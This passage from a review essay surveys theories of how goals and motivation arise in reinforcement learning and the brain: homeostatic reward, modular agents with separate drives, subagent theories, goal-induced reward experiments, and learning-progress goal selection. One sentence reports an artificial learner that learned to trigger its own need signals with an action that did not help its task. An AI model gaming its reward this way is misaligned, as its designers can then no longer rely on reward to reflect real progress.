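They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward will keep its body as close as it can to the set points, provided it discounts future reward. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and the total is the first drive minus the last, so an animal that nearly starved along the way would score as well as one that stayed comfortable. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total over a long life is the first drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted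 sum of all later drives. The agent can then increase its total only by reducing those later drives.

Because the agent learns to predict, it can act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, once a day for eight days. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they presented the cue alone, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory could not explain this response, because it moves the body away from its set point when there is no deviation to correct. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to warm itself in advance because doing so reduced its total deviation from the set point over the following day.

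Food takes time to digest, so the brain needs a way to assign reward sooner. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce the drive. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work a key that put water in their mouths but not one that delivered water straight to the stomach.

The estimate can also be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, and animals seek it anyway. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for very tasty food, and the simulated animal's internal state settled above its set point. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a related failure in artificial agents. The total reward available from the need signals was provably limited, yet a standard learner still learned to trigger them with an action that didn't help with its task.

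### One reward or several

Homeostatic reinforcement learning in this form describes an agent with one learner, because all the needs go into one reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) divided the agent into one module per need. Each module is rewarded only for reducing its own drive. For the two needs above, those drives are 2² = 4 and 4² = 16. Moving the first need one unit closer to its set point gives its module a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, and doing the same for the second gives its module 16 − 9 = 7. Satisfying the second need still brings more reward, but the second need no longer reduces the reward for the first.

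Each module learns its own values, called Q-values, for the available actions. The agent adds the modules' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the food module gives going north a value of 5 and going east a value of 4, while the water module gives them 0 and 3. The totals are 5 and 7, so the agent goes east, although it would have gone north if it had used only the food module's values.

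Russell and Zimdars (2003) called this design Q-decomposition in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They preferred it to designs in which each subagent only recommends an action. A recommendation to go north, for example, would not show that going east is nearly as good for finding food. Russell and Zimdars showed that adding the values can still mislead the agent when the subagents use Q-learning, as they do in Dulberg and colleagues' agent.

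Dulberg and colleagues had several reasons to try separate rewards. Combining needs into one number requires deciding their relative importance, which may be unknown or may change. A single learner also must learn how every feature of a complicated world relates to its overall reward. And it is not clear that the brain converts all its needs into a common currency.

### Four resources in a grid world

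To compare the two designs, Dulberg and colleagues built a square grid world with sides ten steps long. It held four resources, each concentrated around one corner. An agent could see the resources only in the three-by-three block around it, and it also received its own four internal levels as input. At each step it moved north, south, east or west. Each internal level then rose by the amount of the matching resource at the new location and fell by 0.004 through natural depletion. The resources never ran out, but an agent that settled beside one would slowly run short of the other three.

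All four levels started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each agent had one continuous life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves were falling. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable neural network parameters, which the modular agent divided among four smaller networks. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the single-learner agent.

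They first tested how much exploration each agent needed. A learner that always takes the action it currently values most may never find a better one, so programmers usually make it act at random some of the time. The agents started with completely random actions and ended with random actions on 1 per cent of steps. The researchers varied the length of this transition from one step to 10,000 and measured how far the internal levels were from their set points over the second half of the agent's life. The single-learner agent improved with longer exploration. The modular agent performed about equally well at every length, and even with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single-learner agents.

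In the second test, the researchers changed the agent's body halfway through its life. At step 15,000, they fixed the fourth internal level at 20, a value that neither design had encountered, in 50 agents of each design. Before the change, the modular agents had reached stable levels sooner, while the single-learner agents had at first overshot their set points. After it, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady, but the single-learner agents' levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

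The reward formula may explain part of this second result. A level of 20 is 15 units from the set point, which adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum inside the drive formula. If the agent then satisfied another need that was one unit short, that need's module would receive a reward of 1, but the single-learner agent's drive would only fall from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. The change therefore removed almost all of the single-learner agent's reward for satisfying its other needs. The 2022 experiments did not include a single learner rewarded with the plain sum of the four separate rewards, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the formula and how much from having several learners.

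The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the designs with more needs and in a wider range of environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents adapted well to the changes and continued to cope as the number of needs grew. Further analysis suggested that this was because they explored without being told to and their networks represented the problem more efficiently.

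### How one need explores for another

An agent with several needs has a harder exploration problem than one with a single aim. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, gives the example of an agent that has found water and has to keep using that source while it searches for food.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when a modular agent exploits what one module has learned, it also explores for the others. When thirst is most urgent, the water module largely controls where the agent goes, but the food module still learns about every location on the way, including places it would never have chosen. It can do this because Q-learning lets a module improve its estimates from actions it did not favour. Once the agent has drunk enough, a different module gains influence and takes it somewhere else.

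Similarly, the woman who decides to run a marathon might first have gone running because a friend asked her and she wanted company, then discovered that she slept better afterwards. The learner for her need for rest would have learned a new way to meet that need, even though rest had played no part in her decision to go.

Dulberg and colleagues also connect their model to inner conflict, since modules with separate rewards often favour different actions. They think this account could provide a mathematical basis for parts of psychodynamic theory, the tradition that began with Sigmund Freud, or even replace those parts. The 2023 follow-up suggests that the advantages of modular design may explain why people have often described themselves as having "multiple selves".

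This goes well beyond the simulations. The agent resolves each disagreement within a single step by adding four numbers, and the disagreement affects only what the modules learn next. But a person can spend years torn between a career and a family, think about the conflict, and try to resolve it.

### Subagents and protectors

Informal theories of subagents cover lasting conflicts more fully. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) is about akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. For example, someone decides to stop looking at their phone whenever they are bored, because letting their mind wander used to give them ideas, but keeps looking at it.

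Sotala's explanation is that part of the mind was never convinced. Different brain systems send bids for and against an action to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The leading bid suppresses the others until one action is selected. A bid's weight depends on how well that system's choices have worked before and how important its concern is. Checking the phone has been rewarding many times, if only slightly, while the benefits of daydreaming are less certain. The person can shift the balance by vividly imagining the results of a new habit. Picturing being strong and healthy may activate other systems concerned with strength and health, which will then bid for exercise.

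Some subagents have especially heavy bids. Sotala calls them protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems therapy. A protector tries to prevent a repeat of something that was once disastrous, and it can overrule ordinary planning. Sotala imagines a man called Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him agree to everything. This leaves him no time for himself as an adult, so a second protector develops and keeps him away from people who might ask for favours. This only partly works, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. According to Sotala, the protectors can relax if Eric returns to the original memories and realises that disagreement is no longer dangerous.

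Sotala also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on how one part of the mind can influence another indirectly. Minsky was bored and sleepy while working on a problem, and stayed awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In Minsky's terms, Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep. He thought this indirectness was necessary because a mind whose parts could simply switch off hunger or pain would soon die. The modules in Dulberg and colleagues' agent can't influence each other this way, since they affect one another only through the action the agent takes.

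In Sotala's account, unlike in the simulations, a person can gain new subagents during life, and each one's influence can grow. Eric's wish to avoid people, for example, is a new aim that no innate need specifies. But Sotala does not say what reward a protector learns from, how the mind detects that it needs another protector, or how much weight a bid should have. Without those details, the theory can fit almost anything after the fact. One could explain Eric's refusal of a request as a win for his planning system, or his acceptance of the same request as a win for a protector.

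Some of the cases also have simpler explanations. One reader of Sotala's essay considered an animal that avoids open fields after a predator nearly caught it in one. Its fear will fade as it comes across fields without predators, and it does not have to re-examine any memory.

Even very simple subagents can produce behaviour that looks familiar. In one informal simulation, an agent that cannot learn moves around a plane with three attractive points and one unpleasant point, each handled by a separate subagent. At every step the agent considers ten random moves and makes the one with the highest rating from any single subagent. Reaching an attractive point satisfies its subagent for a while, so the agent travels round all three. When the programmer made the unpleasant point much worse, the agent stopped visiting the attractive point behind it, although one subagent still rated moves towards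 it highly. When the programmer added a weak but constant attraction that the agent carried with it, like a phone in a pocket, the agent zigzagged and kept returning to places it had just left.

The programmer also tried having the agent add the ratings together instead of following the strongest one, and it found a compromise position and stayed there. Dulberg and colleagues' agent adds values too, yet it keeps moving between its resources, so a model's lifelike behaviour can depend heavily on the details of its arbitration rule and the values that go into it. The programmer's agent also did not acquire any goals of its own. A powerful new goal drew it away from the original three, but the programmer had added that goal.

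### Whether brains need separate learners

A simulation can show that a design has advantages, but not that brains use it. *Selection processes for subagents* offers reasons to expect that they do. An animal facing a predator of unknown strength might do best to prepare to fight and to flee at the same time, using separate circuits, and then act on whichever plan turns out to suit. Separate systems for finding food and avoiding predators would also be safer, because a harmful mutation might damage only one of them. The essay presents these as rough ideas, and its author does not consider it settled that human brains contain subagents.

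Some recordings of dopamine cells offer limited support for this position. Certain cells respond most to cues for food and others to cues for drink, as they might if each need had its own prediction error. But the cells form a gradient rather than distinct groups, and they also respond to overall value. To show whether people learn this way, researchers would need to test modular models against human behaviour.

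A single learner can also handle changing needs if it receives them as inputs. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, placed an agent in a grid with four rooms, which offered water, food, sleep and play. The agent's desire for each grew by 1 at every step, up to a maximum, and fell to zero when the agent received it. The reward equaled the desire at that moment. If the maximum is high, an agent that stays in one room earns an average of 0.5 per step, one that alternates between two rooms earns 1, and one that cycles through all four earns about 3.3.

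A single network that received its current desires as input learned the circuit when the maximum was high and the two-room strategy when it was low. Shuvaev and colleagues then trained 41 networks without this input, and only one learned the circuit. In a separate test, a network with the input developed cells with opposite responses to reward and punishment, similar to those the researchers had recorded in a part of the mouse brain involved in motivation. Dulberg and colleagues' single-learner agent also received its needs as input, so this experiment does not contradict theirs, but it shows that flexible behaviour in an animal is poor evidence for separate learners.

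A single learner can also reproduce the compromises animals make between nutrients. Biologists study these by giving an animal only one unbalanced food and recording how much it eats. Some animals get as close as possible to the right amount of both nutrients overall. Others accept an excess of one that equals their shortage of the other, or eat the right amount of one and ignore the other. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk to food, using one reward that combined both nutrients. The simulated animal showed all three patterns, depending on how the researchers set its metabolism.

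Inner conflict does not require separate learners either. In a comment on *Selection processes for subagents*, a reader argues that a future situation is too complicated to hold in mind all at once, so people think about one aspect at a time. The same future may attract them when they attend to one aspect and put them off when they attend to another. A runner wants to train when she imagines the finish, then loses the desire a minute later when she imagines the cold. This account fits Byrnes's theory, in which valence attaches to thoughts, and it explains ordinary ambivalence at least as well as the modular account does.

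The modular account also has to explain how needs become comparable. In Dulberg and colleagues' simulation, all four needs had the same set point, starting level and rate of depletion, so their values were already on one scale. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when an agent adds up separate rewards, an unimportant task can take control if its rewards are large enough. If people have one module for thirst and another for loneliness, something in the brain must set the size of each module's rewards, and the simulations do not show what does this.

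### Goals that are not on the list

The most serious gap for a theory of where goals come from is that the designer writes the list of needs. Dulberg and colleagues gave their agent four needs, and it keeps the same four all its life. People, however, take up goals such as running a marathon, for which they have no set point.

The needs on the list could still lead a person to new activities. Keramati and Gutkin note that money and other things that reduce no drive by themselves can gain value by predicting things that do. In a modular version, the learners for the woman's needs for company and rest might each come to assign value to running, and their combined values might then lead her to go running. This repeats the first position with several learners instead of one. It adds an account of how needs compete, but the step from an innate reward to a learned value is the same.

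A more ambitious proposal, still a hypothesis, is that the need to stay alive generates other motives. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) suggests that an agent with a memory in its network, rewarded only for keeping its body stable, might learn to explore and set goals because these help it survive. Designers would then not have to build in curiosity, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* did by giving its agents a need to see new places. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin likewise suggest that the homeostatic approach could extend to human motivation beyond physiological needs.

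Even if one of these proposals succeeds, it will still have to explain why a runner's satisfaction with her finishing time depends on the time she was aiming for. Her physical condition and her need for company are the same whichever target she had set.

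## Third position: holding a goal creates the reward

The third position holds that a person's current goal determines which outcomes the learning system treats as rewarding. This directly explains why a runner's satisfaction depends on the time she was aiming for. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, keeps the goal active and in effect sets the reward function for older circuits deeper in the brain. Those circuits then learn from reaching the goal much as they learn from food.

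In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the outcome matches the goal and 0 if it does not, and the learning equations stay the same. The same outcome can therefore strengthen or weaken a response, depending on the goal. Suppose a volunteer has to find out which of three keys goes with a picture of a carrot, and starts with an estimate of 1/3 for each key. The volunteer presses one and a swirling pattern appears. If that pattern is the current goal, the prediction error is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and with a learning rate of 0.3 the estimate for that key rises to about 0.53. If the experimenter had named a different pattern as the goal, the error would be 0 − 1/3 and the estimate would fall to about 0.23.

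### Learning from patterns with no history of reward

*Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can learn this way. Volunteers learned by trial and error which of two options was better, from feedback that was only partly reliable. In one condition, success brought numeric points, which people already associate with winning. In the other, volunteers saw an abstract fractal image and learned that it would count as success. Each image appeared as a goal only once, so it could not gain value by appearing alongside other rewards.

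The volunteers learned from the images less effectively than from points, but in a way that looked similar. Brain imaging showed reliable reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when the goal image appeared. However, Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (2023), note that prediction errors for goal images did not reach statistical significance in the dorsomedial striatum, although comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between the conditions. This kind of imaging tracks blood oxygen, so it can locate activity in dopamine-rich regions but cannot measure dopamine itself.

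The evidence that the prefrontal cortex sets the reward function is less direct. When prefrontal activity was stronger as volunteers took in the goal, the later reward signals were more reliable. An early version of the paper, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, also reported that people who learned well from goals tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the ability to hold and control information in the mind. Both findings are correlations. Someone paying close attention might show more activity in both regions without one controlling the other.

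### Why abstract goals teach less well than points

In their 2023 study, Molinaro and Collins considered three reasons why people might learn less well from goal images than from points. People might sometimes forget or fail to recognise the goal, keeping it in mind might use up working memory they need for the task, or reaching an arbitrary goal might feel less rewarding.

Volunteers learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures of things such as vegetables or famous monuments. A correct press produced either a "+1" or the goal image. If the outcome was the one they wanted, they had to press another key to "collect" it, which let the researchers check whether they had recognised it. The goal image changed on every trial for one group of 90 people and stayed the same throughout for another group of 93.

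Both groups chose correctly on 79 per cent of trials when learning from points. With goal images, accuracy fell to 65 per cent when the image kept changing and 76 per cent when it was fixed. Most of the drop therefore disappeared when volunteers didn't have to take in a new goal every few seconds, as the working-memory explanation predicts. But a fixed image also lets people attach value to it over repeated trials, and they seem to have done so. Before the task, volunteers in the fixed-image group liked the goal image no more than the other image. Afterwards they rated it 0.65 higher on a five-point scale.

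Forgetting explained little of the drop in learning. Collection errors were very rare, and people who made more of them with goal images did not show a larger drop.

For the third explanation, Molinaro and Collins fitted a model in which a goal image was worth some fraction of a point. In the group with the fixed image, the average fraction was 0.94, with plausible values from 0.69 to 1.21. Volunteers also rated points as slightly more rewarding than goal images, at 3.60 against 3.41 out of 5. This is weak evidence that goal images produce a smaller reward signal. People with lower fractions had a larger gap in learning, but the researchers estimated the fractions from the same choices, so we would expect some relationship.

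### A shorter rule for success

In their later study of reward function compression, Molinaro and Collins propose an explanation of how a goal becomes easier to learn from. At first, people hold the whole goal in working memory and compare each outcome with it. If similar goals keep recurring, they find a shorter rule that is just enough to tell success from failure, such as "all the goal images are purple". This rule moves into long-term memory, where people can use it almost automatically, leaving working memory free for the task.

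A marathon runner could go through the same process. At first she might have to recall a separate target time for each stretch of the course and compare it with her watch. Later she might need only one rule, to run each kilometre in under 5 minutes 40 seconds. She would then finish in just under four hours.

The first of six experiments varied the number of goals, using between one and four pairs of goal and non-goal images in each block of 72 trials. The current pair appeared at the start of every trial, so volunteers didn't need to remember the others. The 54 volunteers still learned less well as the number of pairs increased, although they recognised the goal images equally well throughout. They apparently kept the whole set in mind. Even with a single pair, they learned less well than they did from points, with a plausible difference of 3 to 10 percentage points.

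Volunteers also have more chances to confuse images when there are more of them, so the second experiment kept the number constant. Volunteers saw eight figures, four of which were goals. Each figure had one of two shapes and one of two colours, and was either filled or empty. In some blocks one feature identified every goal. For example, all the filled figures might be goals. In other blocks the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. No single feature or pair of features separates that set from the other four figures, so a volunteer has to check all three.

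The 51 volunteers learned the keys better when a simple rule described the goals, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 percentage points for the improvement. Nobody had told them to look for a rule, and they had seen each goal equally often in blocks with and without one.

This is the best evidence for compression, but recognition errors could also explain the result. Volunteers were much better at recognising which figures were goals when the rule was simple, and a learner who misreads the feedback will learn less from it. In the preprint, Molinaro and Collins considered this explanation ruled out because the difference in recognition did not predict the difference in learning. In the published version, they add an analysis that accounts for earlier collection errors, and conclude more cautiously that recognition errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

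The researchers also used the speed of collection as a sign of how automatically people evaluated an outcome. The average time fell from 422 milliseconds in the first set of goal blocks to 316 in the second, when the same figures returned. It fell more for goals with a simple rule. In both experiments, people learned better in the conditions where they collected faster. The speed of their original key choices had little or no relationship to learning, so general alertness is a poor explanation. A model in which collection speed set the learning rate matched people's choices at least as well as a more complicated one with a separate learning rate for every condition.

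But the direction of causation is unknown. Someone who has already learned the right key expects the goal image and can be ready to collect it, so good learning could cause fast collection.

The other four experiments dealt mainly with rival explanations, and two of them reanalysed the data from 2023. In the fifth, some goal images appeared more often than others within a block, and the frequent ones brought no advantage. Molinaro and Collins take this as evidence against the idea that an image gradually becomes rewarding by accompanying success. In the sixth, learning suffered when an image was the goal on one trial and the non-goal on another, which should not happen if people can assign value by instruction without difficulty. But this result would also be expected if images gain value gradually, since contradictory labels would keep undoing the gain. The case against gradual learning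 therefore depends heavily on the fifth experiment's null result and on the advantage of simple rules in the second.

Molinaro and Collins have no model of how people arrive at the compressed rule or how it changes from trial to trial, and they do not know how the brain implements it. Their volunteers were university students, and the experimenter chose every goal. They also raise the possibility that compression changes what people pursue. Philosophers call the tendency to replace a rich value with a simple measure of it "value capture". For example, a woman who took up running for her health may, after a year of watching her pace, care more about her pace than her health.

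Amir and colleagues propose a more radical version of the third position, in which a goal determines how a person divides up the world as well as what counts as reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible experiences, and group together experiences that are equally good for that goal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want a coffee on the way, they need to separate the routes that pass a café from those that do not. In standard reinforcement learning, the description of the situation comes first and rewards are then assigned to it, whereas in this theory the goal determines both. The proposal fits the results on compression, since a good short rule also ignores differences that do not matter, but those experiments did not test it.

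### Goals as programs that output reward

Recognising an image is a very simple goal. People also invent goals with conditions, sequences and scoring systems, and a theory in which goals supply reward should be able to describe these too. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues represent each goal as a short computer program that takes a record of what someone did and outputs a score.

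To collect realistic examples, the researchers asked volunteers to invent a single-player game with a scoring system in a simulation of a child's bedroom, which had balls, blocks and other objects. Volunteers could explore the room, try out their game and revise it. From the 114 people who finished, the researchers kept 98 games after removing duplicates and descriptions that were unclear or broke the rules. They translated each description by hand into a specialised programming language. Each program has to specify what the player should do and how to score it, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

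In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program checks where the player is standing and what they are holding, tracks the block until it lands, and checks that nothing has broken. A reward function based only on the final state could not account for where the player threw the block from.

The games combined familiar parts in new ways. The researchers counted 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, yet half of the 126 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

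Davidson and colleagues next built a system that generates new games. It first learned to score how human-like a program is. The researchers described each program with 89 features, such as its length, whether it contains redundant conditions and how well its parts fit together. They made a much larger set of bad examples by replacing random parts of the human games. The system then learned to weight the features so that the human games scored higher than the damaged ones.

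The second stage resembles evolution. The system keeps an archive with a separate place for each broad type of game. It repeatedly takes a game from the archive, alters it or combines it with another, and scores the result. The new game enters the archive only if its place is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. This produces variety as well as high scores, since a throwing game's score is never compared with a stacking game's. Half of the 2,000 reported games scored above the median human game.

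A hundred new volunteers rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. Generated games of the same type as a human one did not differ significantly from the human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. They worked substantially differently from the human games, so they were not just copies. Generated games of types that no earlier volunteer had invented struck the raters as harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. Some combined parts that made sense individually but did not belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

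We learn more from these results about what human goals look like than about how people come to have them. Agreement among the judges was fairly low, so small differences are hard to detect. The judges also rated higher-scoring games as less creative, probably because the system favours the most typical games. The system never plays any games. Its programs output a score, which would become a reward in the sense of a learning signal only if a learner adopted the game. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding curiosity or learning progress to influence which games the system favours. The fourth position concerns how a person picks one goal among several.

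They also admit that some goals are hard to express as programs. A marathon time is easy, but it is not obvious what program would correspond to wanting to do well in school or to become "a runner".

### What a single reward leaves out

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that most reinforcement learning models leave out how motivation changes while a person pursues a goal. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), he describes these models as having one overriding goal, to gain as much reward as possible. People feel frustrated when something blocks a goal, disappointed when they have to give it up, and bored when they have no goal. A model that only adds up reward has no obvious way to represent these states.

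O'Reilly's main example is procrastination, which is puzzling if achieving goals is so rewarding. He argues that the brain values the same activity differently before and after committing to it. When choosing a goal, it is cautious and prefers quick, safe outcomes. Once someone is pursuing a goal, each sign of progress is rewarding and other needs become less noticeable. They may keep playing a video game long after they have stopped caring about the outcome. Caution beforehand makes sense because it is so hard to stop later. The difference in how the brain values a task before and after starting would also explain why people keep being surprised that one they dreaded, such as a tax return, is not so bad once they have begun.

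O'Reilly and colleagues had already proposed the two phases in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014). They argued there that it is easier to reason backwards from a goal to the actions it requires than to work out the consequences of every possible action.

In one of their models, a simulated rat called Emery lives in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places. On each run it lacks two things, such as water and vitamins. Separate parts of the model represent the possible outcomes, the plans for reaching them, and the balance of benefit and cost. These parts influence one another until they settle on one target. The model then keeps that target active, and simulated dopamine bursts follow each step of progress towards it, so getting closer to the water is rewarding when water is the target.

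A conventional learner could reproduce some of this if its description of the current state included the goal it had already started on. It could then learn one value for beginning a tax return and another for continuing with it. O'Reilly leaves open how far existing reinforcement learning models can be extended in this direction. A limitation of the model that matters more for the third position is that all of Emery's targets meet bodily needs. O'Reilly lists learning entirely new goals as an unsolved problem.

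### Whether success is itself an innate reward

Supporters of the first position can accept every experimental result so far and still deny that goals create reward. They can argue that people have an innate drive to succeed at whatever they attempt, and that the fractal image is rewarding only because it signals success, much as money is rewarding because of what it can buy.

O'Reilly's theory gives them some support. He writes that goals are not "purely arbitrary and fanciful" and ultimately depend on biological needs. He also thinks satisfaction and frustration are so widespread that the brain probably has innate states whose function is to keep people engaged in goals. Songbirds may be a precedent, since a young bird learns its song but the circuit that rewards it for matching that song could be innate.

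Another version of the reply doesn't require a special drive for success. By the time people are students, they have had years of being praised for meeting targets and embarrassed by missing them. In Byrnes's theory, the thought of having got something right would by then have a positive valence of its own. McDougle and colleagues used each goal image only once, which rules out learned value in the image itself, but the volunteers already knew what it means to reach a goal, so the idea of being correct could still have had learned value for them.

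Two studies come closer to testing this position because they set a person's goal against an established reward. In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins told volunteers in some blocks to aim for "+0" instead of "+1". The volunteers still learned the right keys in these blocks, although they should have learned the wrong ones if points were rewarding whatever the goal. They learned more slowly, with an average accuracy of 77 per cent compared with 83 per cent when the goal was "+1". In the best-fitting model, this difference came from less use of working memory. That model combined working memory with habit and contained no reinforcement learning, which raises a separate doubt about what such tasks measure.

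Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. In most earlier research the best option was always the correct answer, so nobody could tell whether the brain was responding to the option's reward or to its fit with the goal. When Frömer and colleagues separated the two, fit with the goal accounted for most of the choices and brain activity. They also found separate signals of expected reward, so fit with the goal had not simply replaced reward value.

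Both studies show that a goal can outweigh an established reward during a task. But someone who finds "+0" when told to look for it has also followed instructions successfully, which would be rewarding to a person with a drive for success or approval.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A better experiment would remove the experimenter's approval. Each participant could privately choose one of several unfamiliar patterns as a target, with no payment or score attached. The experiment would also separate getting the target from succeeding at something. On some trials the participant's own choice would produce the pattern, and on others a lottery would produce it, with the participant knowing that skill played no part. A coloured frame could appear shortly before the lottery's result to test whether the frame itself gained value, as a tone does when it predicts food.

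If a drive for success makes goals rewarding, the pattern should produce a strong reward signal only when the participant has earned it, and the frame should gain little value. If holding the goal is enough, the pattern should be rewarding whether or not the participant earned it, and the frame should gain value too. The reward effect should then move to a different pattern as soon as the participant chooses a new target.

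As in the devaluation test, the researchers could also try to satisfy the drive beforehand. Half of the participants would first play a game in which they nearly always succeed, and the other half a game in which they rarely do. If success satisfies the drive as food satisfies hunger, the first group should get less reward from their targets afterwards. But winning can also make people want to win again, so the researchers would first have to show that the easy game reduces the effort people will make for another success of any kind.

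These results could rule out a drive for earned success, but not an innate circuit that rewards any match between an outcome and the current goal, whatever caused the match. That circuit would be fixed and take the goal as an input, but it would assign exactly the same rewards as a reward function that changes with the goal. If defenders of the first position fell back on such a circuit, the two sides would disagree only about how to describe the same mechanism.

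## Fourth position: a higher-level learner selects the goals

In nearly all the experiments on the third position, the experimenter chose the goal. Having a target time may well make reaching it rewarding to a runner, but it does not explain why she is training for a marathon rather than singing in a choir. The fourth position adds an upper learner to explain this. The upper learner chooses the goal, and the lower learner works towards whatever goal the person currently holds.

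### Choosing a goal as an action

Gershman formalizes this idea most clearly. The lower level works as in the third position. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the current goal and 0 otherwise, and it keeps a separate value estimate for each goal.

The upper-level learner's actions are choices of goal. Its state consists of the current goal and what Gershman calls the agent state, which covers the facts about the learner that matter for the choice, such as how well it can already do each task. A person chooses a goal, pursues it, changes in the process and chooses again.

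The upper learner also needs something to maximise. Gershman calls this a subjective function because it depends on who is choosing, unlike the result of a chess game, which means the same for every player. A professional cellist may learn nothing from a piece that would challenge a beginner, so an upper learner that looks for a challenge should give the two cellists different goals.

This design resembles the older options framework, in which an agent chooses between whole courses of behaviour. Someone gathering fruit might first choose an orchard, which is the option, and then walk to a tree and pick from it until it is time to move on. This also involves two levels of choice, but the reward is fruit whichever orchard the person chooses, so the reward function doesn't change. Gershman contrasts this with the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding.

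Models that choose subgoals have the same limit. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown trained a network to propose intermediate targets on the way to a distant one. The network learned from remembered routes, after any loops back to places the agent had already visited were removed. Patterns of activity in parts of the model matched those in volunteers' brains during a treasure hunt. But the network chose only intermediate targets on the way to a final goal it had been given.

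Gershman concedes that here, too, a single learner with a fuller description of its situation could do the same job. Using two levels is more efficient because, once the upper learner has chosen a goal, the lower one can ignore everything that matters only for choosing between goals. The drawback is that an agent may stay with a poor goal for too long.

### Learning progress, from robots to people

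Researchers in developmental robotics, who build machines that learn somewhat as infants do, proposed that the upper learner should choose goals by learning progress, the rate at which its performance is improving. Progress is close to zero both on tasks it has mastered and on tasks it cannot learn. Choosing by progress therefore keeps the learner from repeating what it does best and never learning anything new, while also steering it away from impossible tasks, which could take up all its time if it picked what it does worst.

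*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a simulated robot arm facing two cubes. The arm had four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting a cube to a point and stacking one cube on the other. The program used about a tenth of the arm's attempts as tests, and compared the arm's recent success rate for each kind of goal with its earlier one. It then chose among the four roughly in proportion to the size of the change, with some random choices to keep the success rates up to date. Leaving those aside, if the success rate had changed by 0.3 for pushing and 0.1 for lifting, the program would choose pushing three times as often as lifting.

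The arm learned to reach, push, lift and stack, in an order nobody had set. Colas and colleagues then added up to seven distracting tasks, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach. The more distracting tasks they added, the more the arm outperformed one that chose its goals at random.

The program counted falls in performance as well as rises, so the arm went back to practise skills it was losing. After the researchers distorted the arm's perception of one cube, it regained 95 per cent of its earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for an arm that chose goals at random.

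In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether something similar guides people. On each trial, 382 online volunteers saw a cartoon monster from one of four families and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, a single visible feature, such as the size of a flame, determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the preferences were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, the volunteers made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of the volunteers to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the others no aim.

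Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of a family as a weighted sum of two quantities calculated from the last 15 guesses on it: the number of correct answers, and progress, which is the difference in accuracy between the earlier and later guesses. The model with both quantities fit better than a model with only one for 71 per cent of the volunteers who had instructions and 74 per cent of those who did not. Following progress also seemed to be useful. Of the volunteers whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out families where they made many mistakes.

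However, the average weight on progress was barely above zero in both groups, and individual weights varied widely. Including progress can improve a model's fit because some volunteers move towards it and others move away from it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people notice their progress, but weaker evidence that they generally seek it. The volunteers told to learn also spent 37 per cent of their time on the random family, more than on any other.

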